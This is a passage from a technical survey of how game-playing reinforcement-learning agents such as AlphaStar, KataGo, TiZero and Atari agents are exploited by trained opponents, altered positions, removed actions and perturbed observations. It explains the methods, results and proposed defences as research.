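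Favouring difficult opponents matters most when exploits are rare. Suppose an agent always beats 99 of the 100 players in its pool and always loses to the other one. If it chose opponents with equal probability, it would win 99% of its games and face the player that exploits it in only one game in a hundred. Under the formula, the 99 beaten players have a weight of zero, so every game is against the player that exploits it.

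### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the exploiters by leaving them out, again in the simplified setting:

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance is the paper's measure of exploitability, and higher is better. Researchers calculate it by playing every agent in league A against every agent in league B, then finding the Nash equilibrium of a game in which each side picks one agent from its league. League A's relative population performance is its expected win rate at that equilibrium.

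Suppose each league has two agents, and league A's win rates are as follows:

| | Against B1 | Against B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 90% | 20% |
| A2 | 30% | 60% |

If league A had only A1, league B would always send B2, and A would win 20% of games. With only A2, A would win 30%. With both, A can send A1 30% of the time and A2 70% of the time, and it wins 48% of games whichever agent B sends.

League A's score rose even though neither of its agents improved. The rise from 6% to 62% may therefore come partly from having exploiters in the league, rather than from stronger main agents. People never played against the whole league, so the main agents' strength matters more, and Elo ratings are better evidence of it. The main agents gained 284 Elo points when DeepMind added both kinds of exploiter.

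### What these measures miss about outsiders

Relative population performance covers only the agents in the two leagues, so it can't show how well a strategy works if none of them tries it. AlphaStar's agents were also similar in origin, since all of them began by imitating human games and improved through the same learning algorithm.

DeepMind tested the main agents against some opponents from outside the league. It trained these opponents to follow 17 hand-picked strategies, such as building early flying units or building defensive cannons next to the enemy's base at the start of the game (a cannon rush). The main agents beat a growing share of these opponents as training went on.

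People beat AlphaStar on the ladder with a cannon rush, even though DeepMind had included a version of the strategy in its tests. Huang, Wu and colleagues reported in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) that the published recordings show top-ranked players easily defeating it this way. They add that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively, so it often lacked information about what its opponent was building. They do not say how many games it lost to cannon rushes.

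DeepMind's main exploiters became less successful as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust, but the exploiters may also have become worse at finding the weaknesses that remained.

Huang and colleagues favour the second explanation. In their own version of AlphaStar, the exploiters also did worse against the main agent over time. But when they changed how the exploiters searched, the exploiters kept producing opponents that could compete with the main agent. So, at least in their version, the main agent must still have had weaknesses that a better search could find.

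### ROA-Star's directed exploiters

Huang and colleagues at Tencent called their improved system ROA-Star. AlphaStar's exploiters could try anything, which gave them a very large space to search. Most exploiters in ROA-Star have to follow a particular strategy until their next reset. Each strategy is one of 193 taken from human games and lists the first 20 buildings and units to produce, plus totals for the whole game.

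There are two kinds of directed exploiter:

- **Exploitative exploiters** take one of the strategies with which the main agent wins most often. They start as a copy of the main agent and look for weaknesses in how it controls its units.
- **Explorative exploiters** take one of the strategies that the main agent follows least accurately. They start from the network trained on human games and look for plans that the main agent has barely met.

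AlphaStar rewarded agents for how closely their build order matched a target, so an agent could score well by making the common units and leaving out the one the plan depended on. ROA-Star instead rewards its explorative exploiters for each correct item only until their first mistake, then trains them towards the item they missed. In a test on six rare strategies, exploiters with AlphaStar's reward never completed the build order, while explorative exploiters that reached the final item succeeded at it 50% to 80% of the time.

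ROA-Star also addresses the scouting problem. Huang and colleagues trained a second network on human games to predict what the opponent has hidden in the fog of war. During reinforcement learning, the agent earns a reward when new observations make this prediction more accurate, so it learns to scout. One test opponent relied on stalkers that can teleport short distances. After five days of training, an agent with these additions won 52% of games against that opponent, compared with 22% for an agent without the additions.

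After ten days, Huang and colleagues compared the main agents of the two systems by playing them against every agent in both leagues:

| | Their version of AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Win rate against its most difficult opponent | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

The second row is the most useful for judging robustness, because it shows that at least one agent in the two leagues beat the AlphaStar version almost every time. Huang and colleagues, not DeepMind, trained that version, using one race, one map and much less computing power, for ten days instead of 44. The opponents came from the two leagues, so agents from outside them could still do better.

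### Repeated games against professionals

Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star for 50 days, then invited three professional players to test it in 20 games each. The players could watch recordings between games, had a week's break halfway through, and were encouraged to look for weaknesses. Two chose to be paid by result, earning three times as much for a win as for a loss.

ROA-Star won 12 of 20 games against Cyan and 10 of 20 against each of Jieshi and MacSed. Huang and colleagues conclude that the players did not find a strategy that could beat it consistently.

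The order of the games makes this less convincing. ROA-Star was ahead of all three players early on, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. A player who starts behind and finishes level at 10–10 must have won more than half of the later games. Jieshi and MacSed may have found plans that worked, which the overall win rate would obscure because it includes the games they lost while still searching.

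Twenty games are too few to be sure, but they are a better test than MaNa's single win over AlphaStar.

### Trained opponents against Street Fighter agents

Researchers can also measure exploitability by training an opponent against a frozen agent, as in the attacks on robots and KataGo.

Ding's Princeton dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), includes a test of this kind that first appeared in 2024. The victims, trained by several different methods, played Street Fighter II, a one-on-one fighting game, with both sides using the same character. Unlike AlphaStar, they received screen images. For each method, the researchers froze the highest-rated agent on each side of the screen and used PPO to train a new opponent against each until the opponent stopped improving.

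| How the victim trained | Exploiter's win rate, left-side victim | Exploiter's win rate, right-side victim |
|---|---|---|
| Against the game's built-in opponent only | 99% | 99% |
| Against the latest opponent | 96% | 91% |
| Against all past opponents equally | 100% | 95% |
| Against an equilibrium mix of past opponents | 97% | 88% |
| League training | 94% | 94% |

League training produced the highest-rated agent in the experiment, but its agents were about as exploitable as those that had trained only against the latest opponent, for less than a tenth as many steps. An exploiter that wins 94% of its games averages 0.88 points a game on the scale from −1 to 1, if there are no draws. People also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple plans, such as defending and kicking low at the right moment.

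This does not mean that league training was useless for AlphaStar. The Street Fighter league ran on a single server with eight GPUs, and its best right-side agent was rated below the game's built-in opponent. Agents this weak probably still made many ordinary mistakes, which an exploiter could use without finding anything strange.

### A small poker game

*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result with Solly, an agent that plays a small version of Liar's Poker. Each player holds three hidden digits from 1 to 3. Players take turns making higher bids on how often a digit appears across all hands, such as "four 2s", until everyone else challenges a bid. The challenged bidder may raise the bid once instead of settling it. When a bid is settled, the bidder wins one unit from each opponent if it is correct and pays one to each if it is not.

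Solly learned through a form of self-play that penalises its policy for moving too far from a periodically updated reference policy. This method has strong guarantees of reaching a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but Dewey and colleagues also used it with three players, where there is no such guarantee. Even an equilibrium would offer less protection there, because it accounts for only one player changing strategy at a time, and two opponents could change together.

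Researchers measured exploitability in the three-player game by training an opponent to play against two frozen copies of Solly, and repeated this with copies from different stages of Solly's training. The opponent earned about 1 unit a round, out of a possible 2, against an early copy, but only about 0.25 against later copies.

If Solly had played in all three seats, the average would have been zero, so an opponent could still gain by playing differently, but far less than before. In the two-player game, where the theory does apply, an opponent trained in the same way won 56% of 1,000 hands and earned 0.12 units a hand, so by this measure Solly was close to an equilibrium but had not reached one.

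### Why the results differ

These figures exaggerate the difference between the two games because luck matters much more in Liar's Poker. A player with a bad hand may lose whatever they do, so even a perfect exploiter could not win 94% of hands. The drop from 1 to 0.25 is more informative because it compares Solly with an earlier version of itself at the same game.

Game size probably explains part of the difference. Solly's network receives 170 numbers, a hand lasts only a few bids, and Solly trained on billions of hands. A Street Fighter agent works from images and makes many more decisions before it wins or loses. The league's agents trained for about 640 million steps on each side. But even the three-player version of Liar's Poker has about 10¹⁷ possible states, so Solly cannot have visited most of them either.

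The training method may also matter. Solly's method aims to make the final network itself an equilibrium strategy. With training against a pool of past opponents, the guarantee covers the pool as a whole, but the Street Fighter test examined only one agent from it. Both players in a fighting game move at once, so an agent with predictable habits is easy to exploit.

The third possibility is that the search for exploits was weaker in Liar's Poker. The exploiter used against Solly was a small network trained for a million steps. Dewey and colleagues found that a network four times as wide did no better, so size does not seem to have been the limit. They still describe their result as a lower bound, because a better exploiter might find more.

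A test on Pokémon agents shows how much the search for weaknesses can matter. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained agents for the game's official two-against-two tournament format, then trained exploiters against the best ones. Some exploiters started with random weights, and others from a network that had learned to imitate human players. Almost all the agents were about 100% exploitable.

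The main exception was the best agent that had trained with a single team. It resisted notably better when the exploiter started from random weights, but it was also about 100% exploitable by one that started from human play. Testing it against only the first kind of exploiter would have made it seem much more robust than it was. The agent was also a capable player and had won at least one game against a former regional champion.

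None of these experiments varied the game, the training method and the exploiter separately, so they cannot show how much each contributed. For Solly, the exploiter is the easiest to check. Dewey and colleagues could start the exploiter as a copy of Solly, as ROA-Star does with its exploitative exploiters, and see whether it earns more than 0.25 units a round.

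## Changing the position, the scenario or the legal actions

An exploiter has to find a weakness and then reach it through play. An adversary who controls a game's setup can skip the second step and put the agent directly into a situation it handles badly. Researchers have done this by adding stones to a Go board, moving players on a football pitch and taking options away from a poker player.

### Adding stones that should not matter

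*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* describes an attack on four Go programs, including KataGo and Leela Zero. The attacker takes a position from a recorded game and adds one stone, or one of each colour, without changing whose turn it is. The stones go into areas that already clearly belong to one side, where an extra stone usually achieves nothing. The attack succeeds if the program then makes a serious mistake.

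To find such positions automatically, the researchers used an examiner, which was KataGo's 40-block network with 800 visits per move. Write V(s) for the examiner's estimate of the chance that the player to move wins from position s, and s′ for the position with the added stones. For a wrong move to count, the examiner has to confirm five things:

1. Each added stone on its own changes the estimate by at most 0.1, so it is worth no more than a pass.
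2. The stones together also change it by at most 0.1, so |V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1.
3. The program's move in the original position was sound, costing at most 0.15 of its winning chances.
4. Its move in the new position costs at least 0.5.
5. The original move is still good in the new position, and the new move would have been bad in the original one.

The added stones might fool the examiner too, since it relies on the same kind of network. The examiner therefore also evaluated the new position after playing the best move from the original position there, and used the higher of the two estimates.

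An average game has about 600,000 altered positions, too many for the examiner to check. The search saves time by working backwards from the end of the game. A stone that matters late would probably have mattered earlier too, so the search can usually skip it in all earlier positions.

The search also runs the target program on each new position before running the examiner. Suppose the attacker wants the program's win estimate to be wrong by at least 0.5. The examiner's estimates for the old and new positions may differ by at most 0.1, so the program's new estimate has to be at least 0.4 away from the examiner's old one. The examiner's old estimate has already been calculated, so the search can discard every position that fails this test without running the examiner again. This removes more than 99% of the candidates. Overall, the search is usually more than 100 times faster than checking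 every candidate.

### How two stones mislead KataGo

The paper's main example comes from a game that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, played against itself. Black is to move and can kill a large group of white stones by playing at E1. KataGo finds this move with 50 visits.

The attacker then adds two stones at B19 and P1, on the top and bottom edges, which have no effect on the fight. KataGo now plays at E11 to save four black stones instead of taking much more territory at E1. Its network gives E1 such a low probability that a 50-visit search does not discover how good the move is.

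The cause seems to be the order of the moves. The added stones become the most recent moves in KataGo's input. If the last move before the added stones was White's at E3, the network finds E1 even without search.

As a partial fix, the researchers averaged the network's policy over the real move order and one that ends with different moves. Without search, this lowered the success rate from 84% to 58% for attacks that added one stone, and from 100% to 89% for attacks that added up to two.

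### Success rates and the check with human players

These are the results against KataGo on 19 AlphaGo Zero games. One visit means that KataGo used its network without search.

| KataGo's visits | Wrong move, one stone | Wrong move, up to two stones | Wrong win estimate, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
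| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% |

The percentages are shares of games, and a game counts as a success for the attack if KataGo gets even one altered position wrong. At 50 visits, the search for wrong moves tested KataGo on an average of almost 90,000 positions per game. KataGo therefore handles nearly all the altered positions correctly, and the attack works because it can try so many.

The table also stops at 50 visits, while Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 128. The researchers found a mistake at 100 visits but did not measure how often the attack works there. Their examiner was KataGo itself with 800 visits and a hint, so the method is best at finding mistakes that more search would correct.

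Three amateur players, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan, checked 100 randomly chosen examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and accepted the rest after longer thought and discussion. They also confirmed that every wrong move by a network without search turned a win into a loss, but they could confirm only 70% of the mistakes made with search.

The paper describes the mistakes as obvious even to beginners, but the players in the test were well above that level and were given the correct move as a hint. An experienced amateur can easily verify the mistakes, at least when the program does not search, but the test doesn't show that a beginner would have avoided them.

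### Finding chess mistakes without an examiner

The strongest programs are hard to evaluate because nothing better is available to judge them. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing positions that must have the same value. For instance, if a chess position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change its value. A program that evaluates the two versions very differently must be wrong about at least one of them.

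They tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, at 400 visits on 200,000 randomly generated positions of this kind. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, its evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases. A search that repeatedly altered the worst positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. Eight times as many visits reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

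Such failures also occur in positions that people have played. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, but the estimate fell to 0% after the move it recommended.

### Searching for situations that a football agent handles badly

In a game with no obvious symmetries, a researcher can compare the agent with another player in the same situation. Nobody made this comparison for the line-up that the audience chose for OpenAI Five in 2018. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) built it into a search method called MADRID.

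The victim was TiZero, then the leading agent for Google Research Football, a simulated eleven-a-side game. TiZero had trained for 45 days, partly by self-play. The game controls the goalkeeper, and TiZero's network controls each of the ten outfield players separately. For each outfield player, the network receives 268 numbers describing the match and chooses one of 19 actions, such as passing or sprinting.

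MADRID chooses where the ball and the 20 outfield players start. It then measures TiZero's regret, which is how much better another policy would have done in its place:

regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V(A, B) is team A's average result against team B, where a result is 1 if A scores, −1 if B scores and 0 if neither does. Play stops after a goal or 128 steps, compared with 3,000 steps in a full match.

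Suppose the reference team scores in three of four attempts and the fourth ends without a goal, so its average is 0.75. If TiZero takes over the same players and scores in only one of four attempts, with no goals in the other three, its average is 0.25 and its regret is 0.5. True regret would compare TiZero with perfect play, which nobody can compute. Because the reference team is weaker than that, the measured regret is a lower bound on true regret.

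The search keeps an archive so that it finds many kinds of failure instead of variations on one. The archive divides the pitch into 160 cells according to the ball's position, and has a separate copy of this grid for each of 51 reference policies. These are 48 saved versions of TiZero from earlier in its training and the game's three built-in bots. The search works as follows:

1. Fill some of the cells with random situations and measure TiZero's regret in each.
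2. Pick a stored situation and its reference policy, and shift the ball and players by small random amounts.
3. Play the new situation four times with the reference policy and four times with TiZero in its place, always against TiZero, and calculate the average regret.
4. Find the cell for the ball's new position. Store the new situation there if the cell is empty or its current situation has lower regret.
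5. Repeat from step 2, for 5,000 rounds in total.

In random situations, TiZero's average regret was slightly below zero because it was a better player than the reference policies. After MADRID's search, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero in about 90% of the stored situations, and the reference team scored in about 70% of them.

MADRID deliberately keeps the situations where TiZero does worst, so these percentages don't show how often TiZero fails in normal matches. Some of the stored scores are probably also too high, because football results vary from one attempt to the next and a search that keeps the highest of many four-game averages will keep some that were high by chance.

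### TiZero's failures

Samvelyan and colleagues watched the worst situations and identified 11 kinds of mistake. TiZero often passed to a teammate who was clearly offside, which gave the other team a free kick. In some situations its players shot into their own goal, whereas the reference team counterattacked from the same positions and often scored.

Several other mistakes came from TiZero's habit of always sprinting. Its players missed easy chances because they shot while running at full speed, and the reference policies did better by slowing down first. In defence, TiZero's players tried to block opponents instead of tackling them. In one example, an attacker walked past three defenders and scored.

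TiZero also shot from narrow angles, hesitated in front of goal and failed to pass to teammates in better positions. Even the easy built-in bot made those passes. In a few situations, the whole team except one attacker ran back towards its own goal while the ball was near the opponent's, leaving that attacker without support.

An ordinary opponent can use some of these weaknesses. For example, TiZero's defenders struggle against slow attackers, so an opponent can try walking with the ball in a normal match. Samvelyan and colleagues did not test whether this would win full matches.

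### Removing legal actions

An adversary can also restrict the agent's legal actions without changing the position. Kujur (2026) studied this in *When Actions Disappear*, using self-play agents in small poker games. The adversary learns which action to remove at each of the victim's information states. An information state is everything the victim knows when it makes a decision, such as its own card and the bets so far. The adversary must leave at least one action, and the victim does not know that any are missing.

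In the main experiments, the adversary sees the victim's private card, so it must control the software that runs the game. During training, the victim plays 500 hands with the current removals, then the adversary adjusts the removals to lower the victim's score. This cycle repeats 20 to 25 times.

Most of the experiments use Leduc poker, which has three actions and two rounds of betting. Kujur enlarged the deck to create bigger versions and trained a neural-network victim on each. These are its average scores per hand:

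| Victim's information states | Nothing removed | Random removal | Learned removal | Learned score relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 | 2.2 times |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 | 4.6 times |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 | 4.7 times |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 | 4.8 times |

The learned adversary does far more damage than random removal. The ratio of their damage rises from 2.2 to 4.8 in larger games, but mostly because random removal does less harm, so the attack improves less than this rise suggests. The ratio hardly changes after the first increase in game size.

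The adversary gains its advantage by removing actions at important decisions. If a decision comes up in 10% of hands and the forced action is worth 2 chips less than the best one, removing the best action loses the victim about 0.2 chips a hand. Kujur also compared learned and random removal in the smallest Leduc game, with a simpler victim, and learned removal was still about 2.2 times as damaging when both removed actions at the same number of information states.

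In the same game, the attack also worked when the adversary could not see the victim's card. It lowered the victim's score to −1.71, compared with −2.30 when the adversary could see the card and −0.98 for random removal.

### Why more training did not restore performance

Kujur reports that victims do not recover, even if they continue training with the actions removed. In the smallest Leduc game, a normally trained victim scored −0.58 when actions were removed only during testing. It scored −2.65 after further training with the removals, and a new victim trained with them from the start scored −2.71.

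More training made the result worse, probably because the opponent was learning too. The opponent kept all its actions and could learn to exploit the victim's restricted play.

These results do not show that the victim failed to learn, because Kujur did not compute the best score possible with the remaining actions. Kuhn poker, a simpler game, shows why that score matters. Each player puts in one chip and receives a jack, queen or king. The first player can bet another chip or pass, and anyone facing a bet can call or fold. The higher card wins.

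Kujur's adversary removed one of the two actions from every decision that the first player could reach. This leaves only one way to play each card, so the average result against a perfect opponent is easy to calculate:

| First player's card | What the player must do | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Pass, then call a bet | −2 |
| Queen | Bet | −0.5 |
| King | Pass, then fold to a bet | −1 |

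The player has to call with the worst card and fold with the best one, and loses about 1.17 chips a hand on average. Training could not help, because the player has no decisions left to make. The victim in the experiment scored −0.98. Removing random actions from all the decisions was almost as bad, at −0.92.

In Leduc poker, removing one of the three actions usually still leaves the victim a choice, so it could perhaps have played better. Computing perfect play for the restricted game would show how much of its loss was avoidable.

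Kujur also tried two defences. Removing actions at random during training improved the score from −2.45 to −1.82, but training with a set of persistent random removals did not help. Neither defence prepares a victim for losing its most valuable actions.

### Whether unreachable positions count

One could object that these situations are artificial. KataGo learned to win from an empty board, so its play may not matter in positions that its own games would never produce.

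In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) divide positions into those the agent reaches by following its own policy, those it could reach only by playing differently, and those no play could reach from the normal start. They argue for testing agents on the unreachable positions, because an agent cannot have memorised what to do there.

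In the Atari game Amidar, the player earns points by travelling along every line of a grid while avoiding enemies. Researchers trained an agent, then started it with one line already filled in, which cannot happen in the real game. This should make the level slightly easier to finish, but the agent's score fell by a factor of about ten.

Such a failure can show that an agent plays well for the wrong reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that learned Pong partly by watching the opponent's paddle. The built-in opponent follows the ball, so its paddle shows roughly where the ball is. When the researchers made the opponent stand still after returning the ball, the game became easier for people, but the agents did worse. KataGo's dependence on the most recent move looks like a similar shortcut.

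*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) instead judges an agent over the starting conditions it is expected to meet, so a failure in an impossible position does not count. This makes sense for estimating how often an agent will fail by accident, but an adversary may choose conditions that are otherwise very rare.

The more useful test is whether an opponent can create the situation. The altered Go positions are legal, but they arise only if KataGo wastes a turn just before its mistake, either by passing or by playing a pointless stone. An opponent cannot force this, so these failures do not add to KataGo's exploitability. In the cyclic attack, by contrast, an opponent can build the ring through its own play and KataGo's normal replies.

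The same altered position could still matter to someone who uses KataGo to analyse human games, because people do waste moves. In the poker experiments, the adversary changes the rules instead of reaching a rare position. This is a weakness only if someone can interfere with the agent's available actions, or if some of those actions might become unavailable by accident.

A bad result should also be compared with how other agents do in the same situation, which may simply be harder. MADRID uses its reference policies for this. Witty and colleagues trained new agents on the altered versions of Amidar. The agents trained on the version that starts with a few lines filled in scored 77% of what the original agent scored in the normal game, so the original agent's collapse was avoidable.

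### Training from more starting positions

One remedy is to start some training games from unusual positions. Witty and colleagues began each game with 50 random actions, which almost doubled the agent's score in the unreachable positions. *Explore-Go* (2024) suggests that this helps because an agent that trains in more of the reachable positions is less likely to rely on patterns that hold only along its usual route.

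The same approach has helped in chess. According to *Diversifying AI* (2023), AlphaZero misjudged a set of unusual puzzles known as Penrose positions, but judged examples of them correctly after training that started from such puzzles.

*Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses starting positions automatically. It finds positions where the agent's win estimates differ most from how the game ended, and replays them until the estimates improve. This raised the win rate of an already strong 9-by-9 Go program against KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%. Ordinary self-play and random choice of earlier positions brought no improvement.

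That result measures playing strength, and Tsai and colleagues did not report attacking the improved program. They also note that KataGo already started some training games from altered positions. It still misjudged rings, so the choice of positions probably matters more than variety alone.

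## Altering the observations themselves

In all the attacks described so far, the victim received accurate data about the game, even when the opponent or position was unusual. An adversary who can change that data before it reaches the network doesn't need to play the game at all. Researchers have attacked Atari agents, small StarCraft teams and agents that command StarCraft armies in this way, but not AlphaStar or OpenAI Five.

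### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest way to compute a harmful perturbation is the fast gradient sign method, which researchers first used to fool image classifiers. In its basic form it is a white-box attack.

A policy network turns its inputs into a score for each action. Suppose the gap between the scores of two actions is just a weighted sum of the inputs:

gap = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

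To shrink this gap as much as possible without changing any input by more than ε, the adversary lowers every input with a positive weight by ε and raises every input with a negative weight by ε. Input i then reduces the gap by ε|wᵢ|, and these reductions add up.

Each copy of OpenAI Five received about 16,000 inputs. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and every input moves by 0.01 in the harmful direction, each input shifts the gap between two actions' scores by only 0.0001, but 16,000 inputs together shift it by 1.6. If "attack" and "retreat" were the only actions and "attack" led by 1, the usual conversion from scores to probabilities would give "attack" a 73% chance before the change and 35% after it.

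Random changes of the same size have almost no effect because most of them cancel out. The typical shift would be 0.0001 × √16,000, or about 0.013. The size of the shift also depends on the number of inputs. With 96 inputs and the same weights, even the most harmful changes would shift the gap by less than 0.01, although a smaller network would probably have larger weights.

A real network is not a weighted sum, but it behaves roughly like one when the changes are small. The gradient then takes the place of the weights. It states, for each input, how quickly some quantity rises as that input increases. For a policy π that receives observation x and most prefers action a*, a suitable quantity is

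J(x) = −log π(a* | x)

J rises as the probability of a* falls. The altered observation is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x))

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1, −1 or 0. The adversary calculates the gradient once per observation, so the method is fast. It assumes that the agent's favourite action is a good one, since it only pushes the agent away from that action without checking whether the alternative is worse.

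### The first attacks on Atari agents

Huang, Papernot and colleagues were the first to use such perturbations against trained reinforcement-learning agents during play, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017). The group, mainly from Berkeley and OpenAI, attacked agents for four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The agents received the last four frames as 84-by-84-pixel grey images, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

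The agents were trained with three algorithms: A3C, TRPO and DQN. A3C and TRPO produce policies that assign probabilities to actions. DQN estimates the future reward of each action and always takes the one with the highest estimate. A tiny change to the input usually doesn't change that choice, so the gradient is almost always zero and doesn't show the adversary how to alter the input. Huang and colleagues solved this by converting DQN's estimates into probabilities when they calculated the perturbation, while the agent still took the action with the highest estimate.

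In many cases, changes limited to ε = 0.001 cut an agent's score by half or more. This limit is about a quarter of the difference between neighbouring shades of grey in an 8-bit image, so no person could notice the change. Storing the altered frame as an 8-bit image would round the change away, so an adversary would have to alter the numbers after the software had prepared them for the network. That takes deeper access than tampering with a video feed.

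The researchers also tried limiting the total change instead of the change per pixel. At ε = 0.001, the total change across the 28,224 input values could be about 28, enough to turn 28 of them from black to white. For the same ε, concentrating the change on a few pixels did the most damage. In one Pong example, the most damaging change within this limit added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball.

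DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially to small changes spread over the whole image in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each result is an average over only ten games, and some combinations of game and algorithm produced just one agent good enough to test. The ranking of the algorithms is therefore less certain than the finding that the agents are vulnerable overall.

Perturbations calculated on one agent also transferred to agents trained from a different random start or with a different algorithm. The attack grew weaker as the adversary knew less about the victim, but it still lowered the score considerably in most games. Concentrated changes worked almost as well across algorithms as on the original network, perhaps because a fake ball would mislead any agent that follows the ball.

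### Choosing the moment and steering the agent

Many of an agent's decisions hardly matter. When the ball in Pong is far away, moving the paddle the wrong way costs nothing. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore attacked only at moments when the agent had a strong preference, which they measured as

c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a)

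The adversary attacks whenever c, the probability of the agent's most likely action minus that of its least likely, reaches a chosen threshold. If the agent gives "up" a probability of 90% and its least likely action 2%, c is 0.88. If its probabilities range from 30% to 35%, c is 0.05.

At those moments, it used a slower method than the gradient sign, searching for a small change that makes the agent take its lowest-ranked action. The test covered A3C and DQN agents in five Atari games. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them.

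Lin and colleagues also steered agents towards a state of the adversary's choosing. This takes a second network, which learns from recorded play to predict the coming video frames for any sequence of actions. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Sample 2,000 sequences of actions and predict the frame in which each would end.
2. Keep the 400 that end closest to the target, sample new sequences that resemble them, and repeat until a good plan emerges.
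3. Alter the current observation so that the agent takes the first action of the plan.
4. Let the game advance, then plan again from the new position.

Replanning at every step lets the adversary recover when the agent doesn't take the intended action. In three of the five games, the agent ended up close to the target more than 70% of the time when the target was up to 40 steps away. The method did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video predictions were less accurate.

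The targets were positions that the game had reached after a random series of actions. Choosing them this way guaranteed that the agent could reach them, but the experiment therefore did not test whether an adversary could lead an agent into a particular harmful position. Leading an agent to a target would be even harder in StarCraft and Dota 2, because the adversary would have to predict an opponent's hidden moves.

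Later attacks plan the perturbations themselves as a sequence. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a network that bases each perturbation on its earlier ones. On tasks that included Atari games and Google's football simulator, it did about 3% better than earlier attacks that also aimed to lower the victim's long-run score, so those attacks had apparently already achieved most of what an adversary can gain by looking ahead.

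### From pixels to lists of units

The gradient sign method works on any list of numbers, including the unit data that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five received, but many of the changes it produces could not occur in a game. For example, a network may represent a unit's type as a row of zeros with a single 1. Changing each number by 0.01 produces a row that the game could never send, and a one-line check would detect it.

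The adversary therefore has different options for different kinds of data, and most of them leave traces:

| Data | Possible change | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Report a slightly lower value | Health that drops although nothing attacked the unit |
| Position | Move the unit by a cell | A unit inside a cliff, or one that moves faster than it can |
| Minerals in stock | Add or subtract whole units | A total that does not match income and spending |
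| Unit type | Replace it with another type | A unit that changes type between steps |
| Whole entry | Add or delete a unit | A unit that appears from nowhere in full view |

The same fact also often appears more than once in an agent's observations. An agent with AlphaStar's observation format receives both a map of the area within sight and a list of its own units' positions, so changing a position in the list may contradict the map. OpenAI Five received each unit's health over the last 16 steps, so a false current value has to fit the values already reported. Its five copies received nearly the same data, so altering one copy's input would create a mismatch with the other four. Neither system is known to have checked for such contradictions, but the developers could easily have added checks.

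Normalisation also affects how much an adversary must change a raw reading. In the earlier example of a quantity with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the adversary must change the reading by 0.04 to move the network's input by 0.01. If the reading is a whole number, the smallest possible change is 1, which moves the input by 0.25. The adversary then can't make fine adjustments, but each change has a larger effect on the input.

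Clipping the scaled inputs to between −5 and 5 gives the network the same value for every reading above 30, so changing a reading from 50 to 45 has no effect. Clipping does not stop an adversary who can alter the arrays after the encoder has produced them.

### StarCraft agents that receive both a picture and numbers

In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) attacked agents that receive both kinds of input. The researchers, from Purdue University and the US Army's research laboratory, used StarCraft II as a military simulator. The agent commands one army against a scripted enemy on one of two custom maps. It has to attack across a dry riverbed on the first map and defend a base on the second.

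At each step the agent receives a 256-by-256-pixel map image, 287 other numbers such as unit types and health, and a mask that marks the allowed actions. The agent then tells each group of units either to do nothing or to attack towards one of nine areas of the map. This task is far simpler than AlphaStar's, and the agents trained with standard algorithms (A3C and PPO) for at most about 100 million steps.

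The adversary had the network's weights and used the gradient sign method to alter the image and the numbers. It did not alter the action mask, because the researchers considered such changes unrealistic. In most cases the agent's median score fell steeply at perturbation limits of only 0.05 to 0.08. Larger limits did little more damage, and the researchers judged 0.1 the best compromise between harm and visibility.

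On the riverbed map, the altered data sent units to areas with no enemies, or made them move back and forth around one spot. The aircraft, which the agent needed to win, finished with 2% of their health on average. On the defensive map, the army retreated to the bottom of the map instead of going after the enemy.

Dabholkar and colleagues then altered the two inputs separately. When only small changes were allowed, altering the image alone did nearly as much harm as altering both, while altering only the 287 numbers did little. This could be because the image has 65,536 pixels, over 200 times as many values to alter, so small changes can add up to a larger effect on the weighted sum. It could also be because the image shows where the troops are, which probably matters more than most of the other numbers. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, so it is only weak evidence that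 an agent without images would be harder to fool.

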